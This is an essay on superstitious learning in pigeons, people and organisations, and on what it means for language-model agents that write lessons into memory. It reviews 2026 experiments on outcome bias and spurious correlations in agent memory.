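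It's also unclear whether a bird with a ritual has mistaken the cause. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, trained six pigeons to peck one key if they had caused an event and another if it had happened by itself. The birds were fairly accurate when the event was a light going out, but close to chance when it was food. Even with food, they showed no general tendency to report that they had caused the event, and instead favoured the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. In Peter Killeen's earlier version of the experiment, birds favoured whichever answer earned more food. Incentives could similarly affect the lessons drawn from agent runs, for instance when a prompt like Cai and colleagues' requires a memory from every run.

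The pigeon studies therefore give a reason to check where a habit came from before attributing it to a lesson. A language model has no foraging instincts, but its training data contains a lot of advice to clear the cache when a website isn't working. An agent may clear the cache before it has any lessons in memory, then write a lesson that describes what it would have done anyway. If it clears the cache in 70% of runs without the lesson and 75% with it, the lesson accounts for only five percentage points, and deleting it would leave most of the habit in place.

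### Students, levers and buttons

Some people also develop rituals when rewards don't depend on their behaviour. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 undergraduates in a booth with three levers and gave them no specific task. A counter added points at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, whatever the student did, and a red lamp and a buzzer accompanied the points. Three of the 20 developed persistent superstitious behaviour. One made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, another touched many things in the booth, and the third responded in a biased way to coloured signals unrelated to the points.

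Three in 20 is 15%, but with so few students the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. All the students received points, so the experiment also can't show how many would have pulled the levers if no points were given. Some might have, because people have used levers before and expect them to do something.

To show that a coincidence taught an action, an experiment needs a control group that gets the same rewards without the coincidence. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study in which three-month-old infants made about as many sounds when adults' attention followed a sound as when adults gave them attention regardless of what they did. Without the second condition, the researchers could easily have concluded that the infants had learned to make sounds to get attention.

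*Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) describes an experiment closer to the situation of an agent that takes several steps. Pressing one button sometimes earned a reward and pressing a second button never did, but most people pressed both. They often pressed the useless button shortly before a press on the other button earned a reward, much as an agent might clear the cache before a successful export. When the experimenters imposed a delay between a useless press and any reward, the useless pressing decreased or stopped. Because they changed the pairing itself, this is better evidence for accidental reinforcement than Ono's experiment. However, some people who had the delay from the beginning developed more complicated superstitions.

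Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise a different explanation for such results in people. Someone who notices a coincidence may put it into words as a rule and then follow the rule, so the behaviour no longer depends on further coincidences. This makes the human experiments harder to interpret as conditioning but more relevant to an agent that writes lessons.

Rules about prevention are especially hard to correct. In experiments by Aeschleman and colleagues, which the same review describes, some people tried to keep the word "bad" off a screen, though nothing they did affected it. Those who saw the word only every six minutes, or never, were more confident that they had found a method than those who saw it every few seconds. An agent can make the same mistake about its precautions. If one exported file in a hundred is damaged, a useless precaution will appear to work 99 times out of 100.

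### Acting so often that there is nothing to compare

Psychologists call the belief that one controls an unrelated event an illusion of control. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* treats it as one form of a more general illusion of causality, in which people believe that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. People can develop this illusion without being involved themselves, just by hearing that someone took a fake medicine and felt better, so a model that reads another agent's log isn't necessarily safer from it than the agent itself.

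Frequent success strengthens the illusion of control. In both experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people reported more control over a light bulb when it lit up more often. In the first experiment, those who felt more in control also persisted longer as the returns diminished. A useless step should therefore seem more effective on a dashboard where 80% of exports succeed than on one where 20% do.

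Acting too often also removes the trials that would show what happens without the action. In *Illusion of Control*, Helena Matute (1996) exposed students to unpleasant noises that they couldn't control. Students who tried to stop the noises acted at almost every opportunity and came to believe that their actions worked. Others were asked to find out how much control they had. They held back on some trials and were much better at recognising that they had no control. The two groups also had different goals, so the missing trials may not explain the whole difference.

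A calculation shows how much those trials matter. Suppose exports succeed 80% of the time whether or not the agent clears the cache, and it clears the cache in 95 of 100 runs. There is about a 26% chance that at least two of the five runs without clearing fail. The success rate in those five runs would then be 60% or less, so clearing the cache would appear to raise the success rate by about 20 points or more. If the agent clears the cache in 50 runs and skips it in 50, chance produces a gap that large in favour of clearing only about 1% of the time.

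An agent trying to finish a task is like the students who were trying to stop the noise. Skipping a step that seems to help looks like an unnecessary risk, so an agent that relies more on a lesson collects less evidence about whether the lesson is true.

### Judging a decision by its result

A person can understand what caused an outcome and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, along with the results. Although the students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, they rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The students who were asked whether results should affect such ratings said no, but results still affected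 the ratings they gave.

This outcome bias is a different mistake from an illusion of causality. Suppose an agent needs a PDF and happens to get one from the random "quick export" button. The agent would be right that the button produced the file, but "use quick export for PDFs" is a bad lesson because the menu was twice as likely to work. With the cache step, the agent is wrong about the cause, and runs without that step would expose the mistake. They wouldn't help with quick export, where the agent needs to compare the button's chances with the menu's, using what it could have known before it clicked.

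Results are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. If the agent doesn't know how reliable the button is, a failure should lower its estimate of that reliability. Baron and Hershey's students already had the relevant information, so they had no good reason to judge the choice by its result. A language model that writes a lesson from a log is often in between, because some of the odds are stated on a help page and others are unknown. Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* examines how luck affects what such models write.

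## Research on superstitious learning in organisations

A company's procedures work much like an agent's written memory. Someone turns an experience into a rule, and people who weren't there follow it later. The evidence on how such rules go wrong is less controlled than the pigeon experiments, because nobody can rerun a company's history, but it comes from people who were trying to learn and had a lot at stake.

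### Lessons without their history

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations as learning by turning conclusions about the past into routines. A routine can be a written rule, a form, a technology or the usual way of doing things, and it can outlast the people who started it. New staff learn the routine but usually not the events behind it.

Suppose a new employee finds "clear the cache before exporting" in the team's manual. If the manual added that someone had once cleared the cache before an export that worked, the employee could see how weak the evidence was. Without that note, the employee can't tell whether anyone tested the rule. An agent that reads a one-line lesson can't tell either.

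Organisations also have to decide what counts as success. Levitt and March observe that organisations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either, so the threshold for success matters. That threshold changes as companies redefine their indicators and adjust their targets to past results. Departments also judge the same result by different goals, and new leaders tend to judge earlier results more harshly than their predecessors did.

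According to Levitt and March, superstitious learning occurs when "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but people are wrong about how actions and outcomes are connected. It often arises when an organisation's actions have little effect on whether its results count as a success. Almost any routine succeeds in very good times, so the organisation keeps the ones it started with. It keeps switching routines in very bad times because they all fail. Quickly adjusting a target to match the latest results also leads to superstitious learning, because beating the target becomes almost a matter of chance.

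An agent could make both mistakes. If 98% of its exports succeed whatever it does, it will soon have a long list of habits with high success rates. If only 2% succeed, it will abandon each habit after a try or two. Its notes will hardly change in the first case and will change a lot in the second, but they won't show which steps matter in either case.

Levitt and March distinguish superstition from a competency trap, in which an organisation gets so good at an inferior procedure that a better one looks worse. Suppose an agent has detailed notes on exporting through a menu and succeeds 80% of the time. A new export tool could reach 95% with practice but manages only 60% at first, so the agent goes back to the menu and never gets the practice. It is right about the cause of its success, and the menu is the better choice for the next task.

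Their paper reviews theory and earlier studies, so it explains how superstition can arise but not how common it is. They also stress that organisations do learn. In aircraft production, for example, the labour cost of the $n$th airframe roughly followed $C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$. If $a$ is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% each time the total number built doubles. A factory can improve this much while still keeping several useless steps.

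### Learning from very few cases

Some events, such as accidents and mergers, are too rare for an organisation to learn from by repetition. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two alternatives. An organisation can study each event in more depth, collecting more details and interpretations, or it can simulate experience by working out what might have happened. Levitt and March warn that these hypothetical histories introduce their own errors.

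More detail about one case helps if it reveals how something works, although it's still only one case. If the log shows that the dashboard built the file from the database after the agent clicked "export", the cache can't have mattered. But if the extra detail only lists everything else the agent did, it adds more actions that could be mistaken for causes.

Another remedy is to pool experience with other organisations. Levitt and March point out that the pooled experiences may not be independent, and part of what an organisation learns from others may repeat what it already knew. Agents that share a memory could have the same problem. Suppose ten agents read the same note about the cache, clear the cache, and each record a successful export. The shared memory then holds ten apparent confirmations that all stem from one coincidence.

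Levitt and March also recommend making fewer, larger changes, one at a time, because frequent small changes alter the situation before anyone has enough results to understand it. ReasoningBank, by contrast, can add three items after every episode, or thirty after ten episodes. That may be a reasonable way to raise average performance quickly, but if the success rate changes, nobody can tell which item was responsible.

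### A study of bank mergers

Maurizio Zollo looked for superstitious learning in real companies and published the study in 2009 as *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*. The details below are from an earlier working paper, *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005).

Zollo argues that experience builds both competence and confidence, and that a company gets into trouble if its confidence grows faster than its competence. This is likely to happen in mergers because it is hard to judge, even afterwards, how well one went. The acquired bank no longer has separate accounts to check once the buyer has absorbed it.

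In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions since 1985 and were still independent, 51 replied. After Zollo excluded incomplete replies and banks with too few acquisitions, 29 banks and 167 acquisitions remained. The study used five main measures.

- Perceived past success: the share of a bank's earlier acquisitions that one of its senior managers rated "OK" or "great" on a five-point scale.
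- Actual performance: the buyer's stock return over three years, compared with companies of similar size and similar market value relative to book value.
- Experience: the number of earlier acquisitions.
- Written knowledge: the number of tools the bank had developed for managing acquisitions, such as checklists, manuals and planning models.
- Variety: how much the banks it had bought differed in profitability before the purchase.

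The managers' ratings had almost no relation to the stock returns, with a correlation of 0.06. After controlling for size, location and several other factors, Zollo found that banks with perceived past success one standard deviation higher had three-year returns about 21 percentage points lower after their next merger.

The relation also depended on the other three measures. The figures below, calculated from Zollo's full model, show the change in return for each additional standard deviation of perceived past success.

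| Type of bank | Change in three-year return |
|---|---|
| Average in experience, written knowledge and variety | −14 points |
| One standard deviation more experience | −32 points |
| One standard deviation more written knowledge | +5 points |
| One standard deviation more variety | 0 points |
| One standard deviation more experience and more written knowledge | −13 points |

Experience made the relation worse, while written knowledge and varied experience weakened it. More experienced banks also tended to have more written tools, so the last row probably describes a typical experienced bank better than the second row does. Zollo suggests that writing things down forces managers to state what they think caused each outcome, and that varied experience gives them contrasting cases.

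This evidence is observational, and the negative relation has other possible explanations, such as regression to the mean, in which an unusually good run tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Zollo argues that overconfidence is more likely because the effect grows with experience. Regression also seems unlikely because the ratings barely tracked returns, so a bank with high ratings hadn't necessarily had a good run.

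A more serious problem is that managers gave the ratings in 1996, after all the mergers had taken place, so the ratings may not match what anyone believed when deciding on the next deal. A disappointing recent merger could make earlier ones look better by comparison, which would produce the same negative relation without any overconfidence.

Stock returns are also an imperfect measure, because they reflect the whole bank and depend on what investors expected. If investors already admired a bank's record, its shares may have been too expensive to do well even after a good merger. The 167 mergers provide much less evidence than 167 independent cases would, because only 29 banks made them, although Zollo reports that the results held after adjusting for the most active buyers. Better-run banks may also write more manuals, so good management may explain more of the results than the manuals do.

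The study therefore gives moderate support to the idea that a company's belief in its own success can be a poor guide, and that experience alone doesn't fix this. It is weaker evidence about superstitious procedures, because Zollo didn't measure confidence directly or examine any particular procedure. We also can't assume that agents would get the same benefit from written tools, because a bank's manual may draw on years of deals and staff discussions, while an agent's lesson may come from one run.

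Zollo contrasts overconfident banks with Intel, which built new chip factories as exact copies of existing ones, down to the colour of the walls and the size of the screws. The wall colour presumably doesn't affect the chips, but Intel's managers knew they couldn't tell which features mattered, and copying a colour is much cheaper than ruining a factory's output. An agent could acknowledge the same uncertainty by writing "I have always cleared the cache first and have never tried without it."

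### Good options dropped after a bad first try

Learning from experience can also lead a company or an agent to give up something that works. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose an agent can export a report through a menu or with a keyboard shortcut, and each method fails 20% of the time. The agent tries each once and never retries one that failed. There is a 64% chance that both work, a 4% chance that both fail, and a 32% chance that exactly one fails. If exactly one fails, the agent will keep wrongly believing that the method that worked is more reliable, because it never tests the other again.

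The agent will also underestimate these methods on average. If the menu works the first time, the agent keeps using it and its estimate settles near the true rate of 80%. If the menu fails the first time, the estimate stays at zero. The average estimate over many agents is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64. Overestimates don't last, because if a method that works only 40% of the time succeeds at first, the agent uses it again and soon finds out how unreliable it is.

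This is a risk for memory systems that take only warnings from failed runs, because a baseless warning such as "Don't use the menu" is harder to correct than a baseless instruction such as "clear the cache". An agent that clears the cache before exporting reports may one day skip that step and find that the export still works, but an agent that avoids the menu learns nothing more about it.

Denrell and March show that the bias works against risky and new options in particular. A new method often does worst on its first few tries, when the agent has the least practice with it. Learning more slowly, or remembering less reliably, reduces the bias but also lets bad methods survive longer. Suppose the agent drops a method only if its first two tries both fail, instead of after one failed first try. The chance of losing a method that works 80% of the time falls from 20% to 4%, but the chance of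 keeping a method that works only 20% of the time rises from 20% to 36%.

The effect can occur even when an agent only tries an option less after poor results, without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Across learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. Ten more results shrink an early average of +1 to about +0.17, but a single further result shrinks an early average of −1 only to about −0.67.

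Careful reasoning only partly solves this. Denrell proves that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are right on average, but that under standard assumptions most still underestimate the option. The bias in simple averages disappears as the number of tries grows, so it matters most to an agent with little experience.

If poor early results lead to more tries instead of fewer, the bias reverses. Agents often repeat a failed step until it works. Suppose a button works on half of all clicks, and an agent clicks the button until it works, then records the share of clicks that worked. The recorded share will average about 69%, because the agent always stops on a success.

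Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in people, but missing information doesn't always fully explain the effect. In one of two experiments in *The road not taken*, people kept a false bad impression of an option they seldom saw. This happened when the possible outcomes were a loss or nothing, but not when they were a gain or nothing.

*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared how people responded when an option improved and when one got worse. People who saw only the results of their own choices later picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. When people saw the results of both options, the figures were 52% and 64%, so the gap was about half as large. Showing an agent what would have happened with the menu might similarly correct only part of a false belief.

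### How credit reaches the intermediate steps

Many steps in an organisation bring no reward themselves but make a later success possible. To learn which of these steps are useful, people need some idea of which intermediate positions are promising. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) studied this in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, using a simulation based on temporal-difference learning, a method that compares successive forecasts of reward.

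The simulated organisation faces ten switches, which can be set in 1,024 ways, and only one setting earns a reward. It starts from a random setting and can change one switch per move. It has no map, and at first it values every setting at zero. Once it finds the solution, it raises its estimate of the move that got it there. In later episodes, it uses its own estimates to credit intermediate steps, so a move gets credit if it leads to a setting that the organisation already values, even though that setting earns no reward.

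The first search took more than 1,000 moves on average. After 100 episodes, organisations that credited intermediate steps needed about 22 moves, compared with 192 for those that credited only the final step. When they had some knowledge to go on, 92% of their moves brought them closer to the solution.

Denrell and colleagues then varied how many earlier moves got credit at once. Organisations that credited 30 moves improved quickly over the first few episodes, then levelled off. Those that credited one move at a time started more slowly but eventually did better. The first search is largely a random walk, so crediting the last 30 moves makes many pointless moves part of a routine. Denrell and colleagues call this learning "mostly superstitious". Crediting one move at a time builds knowledge from the solution outwards, starting where the evidence is best.

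But even a clumsy routine was much better than none. How much superstition is acceptable therefore depends on how often the agent will repeat the task. A procedure that works but includes a useless click is worth storing as it is if the agent will export this report five times, though finding and removing the click may be worth the effort if it will do so 5,000 times.

Unlike the simulated organisation, a language model starts with beliefs. If one of these is that an empty cache is a step towards a good export, the model can give credit for clearing the cache before any export has succeeded. This can save a lot of searching if the belief is right, but if it is wrong, the model's judgement of the substep will seem to confirm it without any new evidence.

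### Near misses and failures

An organisation should worry about successes that were near misses, which are events that could easily have ended badly but didn't, because of luck. Suppose the agent is emailing a client a report that contains confidential figures, and it accepts the address that the mail program suggests without checking it. The address belongs to another company but is out of date, so the message bounces and the agent resends the report to the right client. The outcome label is "success", although the agent almost sent the figures to the wrong company.

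In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and higher than after a failure. In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on the risk of failure and told some of them about earlier near misses. Those who were told about the near misses felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

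A near miss is evidence of safety when the risk is unknown. An agent that initially treats every probability of failure as equally likely should lower its estimate of the risk from 50% to 20% after three safe runs. But these people, like the students in the outcome-bias studies, already had figures for the risk, so the near misses gave them much less reason to feel safe.

How people describe a near miss also affects the risks they take. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and fewer when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The wording of a lesson could affect an agent similarly. "The suggested address bounced, so I resent the report" and "I nearly sent the report to the wrong company"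 describe the same run, but only the second gives the agent a reason to check the address next time.

There is also good evidence that organisations learn from failure. In a 2010 study, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Zollo describes a 2002 study by Mathew Hayward in which companies did better in their next acquisition if their earlier ones had included small losses rather than gains.

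Rocket launches are unusually well suited to this kind of learning. A lost rocket leaves little doubt about the outcome, engineers have detailed measurements of the flight, and another failure would be so expensive that a long investigation is worthwhile. An agent whose client replies "we needed a PDF" is in a fairly similar position, unlike an agent that receives only the label "failure".

These studies also measure how organisations perform after failures, but not which lessons the organisations learned. They support examining what went wrong in a failed attempt much more strongly than saving the parts that seemed to go right, because saving those parts requires knowing that they helped.

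### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Some organisational superstitions exist because they serve someone's interests. Levitt and March note that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a policy often conclude from its failure that the organisation should have pursued it harder. An agent has no career or department to protect, but in systems such as ReasoningBank the same model acts and judges the result, so it may miss a mistake while acting and again while judging.

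Levitt and March argue that promotion also makes executives overestimate how well they can control risk. If 1,000 managers each make five decisions that are coin flips, about 31 of them will be right every time. A company that promotes those 31 will have confident leaders with perfect records and no special skill. Developers can make the same error with agents' memories. If they try 32 versions of a memory on a few tasks and keep the one with the best score, they may be picking the luckiest.

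Staff turnover damages an organisation's knowledge, but it can also break bad habits. In one version of Denrell and colleagues' simulation, credit went back 50 moves, and newcomers with no knowledge replaced about a tenth of the members halfway through. Search time immediately rose about tenfold, to more than 300 moves. It eventually became a few moves shorter than without turnover, because the newcomers explored alternatives to the superstitious routine. A company might not survive long enough to benefit, but a developer can copy an agent's memory, delete part of it in a test environment, and restore it if the agent does worse.

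Forgetting can help people in a similar way. An employee who sometimes forgets to clear the cache may notice that the export works just as well without it. Levitt and March warned in 1988 that automated retrieval would remove such accidental experiments and make learning harder. Their warning applies to an agent that gets the same lesson in its prompt every time.

Agents also keep better records than people usually do. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found only 22 near misses in the reporting system for 2020, because most nurses didn't report them even though the rules required it. An agent's trajectory records the bounced email automatically. The information is lost only if the model that writes the lesson relies on the label "success" and leaves out the bounce.

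The biggest difference is that an agent can often repeat a task with little effort. The banks in Zollo's study took a decade to complete 167 mergers and couldn't redo any of them under a different plan. An agent could run the same export 167 times in an afternoon, clearing the cache in about half the runs, chosen at random.

Some agent tasks can't be repeated so freely, however. A client would notice repeated copies of the same report, and a payment or a deleted file may be impossible to undo. Without a realistic test environment for such tasks, the agent is in much the same position as a bank after a merger, because it sees only one outcome and can't tell how the alternative would have turned out.

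## Controlled experiments on lessons written by language models

Unlike a company's history, a language model's task can be repeated with a different outcome. A researcher keeps the task, the decision and the evidence the same, assigns success or failure arbitrarily, and checks whether the lesson the model writes changes its next decision. Nakayashiki did this with 11 models in October 2026. Two other studies from 2026 put false patterns into models' memory and measured how often the models followed them.

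### Assigning the outcome

Nakayashiki's experiment used 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost and differed only in reliability. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its last few hundred runs, and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one task, the tools had worked in 202 and 145 of 240 runs. The records were long enough that one more result couldn't change which tool had the better record.

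The experiment had three stages.

1. Script a run: in a prepared trajectory, an agent reads both tools' records and calls one of them. It picks either the better tool, which is a sound decision, or the worse one. The run then ends in success or in a passing error, such as "temporarily unavailable". Every task had all four combinations.
2. Write: a model reads the trajectory and writes a lesson. It works under ReasoningBank's released instructions, which have one wording for successes and another for failures, with small changes to suit the tasks.
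3. Read: a fresh session of the same model sees the task, both tools' records, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It names the tool it would call first.

Some readers got a note with the lesson from the run they had just been told about, and others got the lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome. For comparison, some got an irrelevant fact about the task, and others got a bare order to call the worse tool first.

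The reader already had the full record and the previous result, so the lesson gave it no new evidence about the tools. An ideal reader who knew this would choose the same tool whichever note it received. Nakayashiki published the plan, the tasks and the analysis code before the main run, which rules out choosing an analysis to suit the results. The models gave 90,084 valid answers.

### Bad luck carried over, good luck hardly did

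Readers given a lesson the model wrote after the better tool failed by chance chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for readers given the irrelevant note and for readers given a lesson the model wrote after the same decision succeeded.

The main contrast also subtracts whatever effect the news of the failure had by itself. After a success of the better tool, readers chose the worse one 0.1% of the time, with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note. The contrast is therefore

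$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

The lesson harmed readers' choices only in combination with a reported failure. When readers saw the same failure lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. A lesson like this could therefore stay in memory with no effect until the better tool happened to fail again. In the sample task, the better tool fails about 16% of the time, and switching lowers reliability by about 24 points. If 11% of readers switch after each failure, the average loss is about 0.16 × 0.11 × 0.24, or 0.4 percentage points per run. Few benchmarks would detect a loss that small, although the same calculation gives about 1.3 points for the most affected model.

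No reader got a note that recorded the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the same failure twice rather than from what the lesson recommended.

A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect. Readers then chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note, and the contrast was 0.2 points. A note could still change their choices, since 12% chose the worse tool when the note ordered them to. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the model most affected by its own lessons in this condition, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

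### When a failure might mean something

Switching tools after a failure can be reasonable, because the tool that failed may still be broken. To account for this, Nakayashiki added a sentence to half of the tasks saying that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The contrast was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the other half.

The 4.2 points are clear errors, because the record had ruled out the only good reason to switch. The 18.1 points are harder to judge. In the sample task, switching makes sense if the reader thinks the chance that the better tool is still completely broken is above about 28%. That seems too high for a tool that the prompt described as operational and whose record had been stable for months. Readers given the irrelevant note had the same grounds for suspicion and almost never switched. So the lesson probably made the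 failure look more meaningful than the evidence warranted, even where some suspicion was reasonable.

### Differences between models

The models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The two middle columns, with changed instructions, are explained below.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, released instructions | Lesson, with a note on judging decisions | Lesson, one instruction for both outcomes | Order to use the worse tool |
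|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 41.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
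| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% to 0.4% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the unaffected models write better lessons or read them more critically. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 called the failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised staying with the more reliable tool, which suggests that better lessons explain part of the difference.

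Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name wouldn't have identified the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures and never chose it afterwards, while Grok 4.7 named it in none of its lessons and still switched to it in 10.5% of cases. In one lesson, Grok called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check", which is bad advice when the record covers hundreds of runs.

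The three harmful lessons that Nakayashiki prints are misgeneralised rather than superstitious. They advise switching tools after an error within a run, but readers applied them at the start of the next run. In the sample task, trying the second tool after the first has failed raises the chance of finishing that run from zero to about 60%, if the run allows another call. But starting a new run with the second tool lowers the chance of success from 84% to 60%. Three examples are too few to show how common this error is, but adding "only within the same run" to such a lesson might prevent it.

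### Two changes to the instruction

ReasoningBank's failure instruction presupposes that something about the run was at fault, and Nakayashiki tested two ways of changing this.

One change added three sentences to the existing instructions to warn the model directly against outcome bias. The model had to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, was told that a single outcome doesn't settle this, and could recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The change lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

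The other change replaced both instructions with one that didn't presuppose success or failure and told the model to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. This brought the rate down to 3.1%. The new instruction combined neutral wording with permission to change nothing, so it isn't clear which helped more.

Neither change worked for every model. The warning helped Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 a great deal but made no clear difference for Qwen 3.8 Max or Kimi K3, which both improved sharply with the single instruction. Neither had much effect on Mistral Large 4. A developer would need to test such a change on the model that will write and read the lessons.

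The experiment was also an easy test of both changes, because none of its failures meant that a tool had become less reliable. If the dashboard's export menu stopped working after a redesign, an agent should learn from the first failure or two, but a model that is allowed to write "nothing needs to change" might not. An instruction that lowers the error rate after bad luck is worth having only if the agent still notices real changes, and the experiment doesn't measure that.

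### What this means for a step that went well

A failed episode often contains sound decisions. In this experiment, the agent had chosen the better tool, but the lesson from the failure sometimes led it to abandon that tool. The hot stove effect could start the same way in the report example if the agent picked the export menu for good reasons, saw the export stall by chance, and wrote a lesson that sent it to the less reliable "quick export" button next time.

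Both the writer and the reader in this experiment knew how often each tool had worked over hundreds of runs, so the result for lucky successes is less reassuring than it looks for agents that save the parts that worked. The worse tool had 145 successes in 240 runs, and one more raises its estimated reliability from 60.3% to 60.5%. If an agent has no record and starts out treating every success rate as equally likely, one success raises its estimate from 50% to 67%. Choosing that tool over an untried one is then reasonable, even if the success was luck.

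By the same calculation, an unlucky failure would also have more effect without a record, lowering the estimate from 50% to 33%. So the experiment probably understates how strongly a single outcome affects an agent that has only its own notes, although nobody tested such an agent.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the difference between good and bad luck. In the scripted runs, the agent explained a sound choice by saying that the tool was more reliable, but gave no reason for an unsound one, which may have made the model less likely to recommend the unsound choice. Also, only the failure instruction asks for ways to prevent what happened.

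The experiment also didn't include a step that had no effect, such as clearing the cache. Its agents only chose between two tools that could both do the job and had long records. Every lesson came from a whole run with a single outcome, so the experiment doesn't show what a model writes when it has to separate the good parts of a failed run from the bad ones.

### Three kinds of false pattern

*The Trap of Trajectory* comes closer to addressing idle steps, because it studies features of past runs that correlate with success without causing it. It classifies these features by how the misleading correlation arises.

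- Explicit confounding: something in the record causes both the feature and the success. In household tasks that involve cooling food, agents go to the fridge early and usually succeed. A memory of these runs links early fridge visits with success, although the type of task explains both. In the data, the correlation was 0.62 and fell to 0.03 among runs of the same type.
- Unmeasured confounding: the common cause isn't in the record. Well-tuned agents explore a room in a spiral and also succeed more often. The memory contains the spirals but not how good each agent was.
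- Collider bias: the link arises from choosing which runs to keep or retrieve. A run can be short because the agent worked efficiently or because the object happened to be nearby. If the system retrieves only short runs, the object's location can appear to be connected with success.

Keeping only successful runs in memory also creates collider bias, because a run's outcome affects whether it is stored. If an agent clears the cache in 70% of its runs and this makes no difference, about 70% of the stored successes will include that step. The failed runs include it at the same rate but aren't stored, so the agent can't tell from its memory that the step is useless.

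The researchers built the benchmark from existing data on household tasks, school science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. For each dataset, they constructed a causal graph showing which variables affect which others. They looked for pairs of variables that were correlated although the graph contained no causal path between them, and kept a pair only if a statistical test confirmed that the proposed common cause or selection explained the whole correlation. As a second check, they edited or replayed runs with one variable held fixed. This left 21,972 pairs.

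The researchers then added records with these patterns to the agents' memories, without changing the tasks, and asked questions that a model would get wrong if it relied on the pattern. One question was whether, based on its memories, an agent should keep exploring in a spiral. The table gives results for one of the three models, Qwen3.6-27B, on the household tasks. A-Mem retrieves entries by the similarity of their text, and AriGraph stores them as a network of linked facts. CAMEL is the correction the paper proposes.

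| Memory | Ordinary tasks solved | Followed explicit confounding | Followed unmeasured confounding | Followed collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| A-Mem with CAMEL | 83.9% | 20.5% | 42.5% | 14.8% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |
| AriGraph with CAMEL | 93.8% | 33.7% | 58.1% | 27.4% |

Memory helped a lot on ordinary tasks, but it also made models follow the false patterns far more often. Unmeasured confounding was usually the most misleading kind, which makes sense because the memory contains no other explanation for the pattern. *The Trap of Trajectory* also found that retrieving one false pattern lowered the accuracy of several later decisions in the same task.

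However, the comparison with no memory exaggerates the danger. The researchers put the false patterns only into memory, so a model without memory never saw them. The increase from about 7% to 62% shows that a model often follows a false pattern in its memory, but not that adding memory to an ordinary agent raises its error rate by that much. A fairer control would be a model that answers the same questions with only the original records in its memory.

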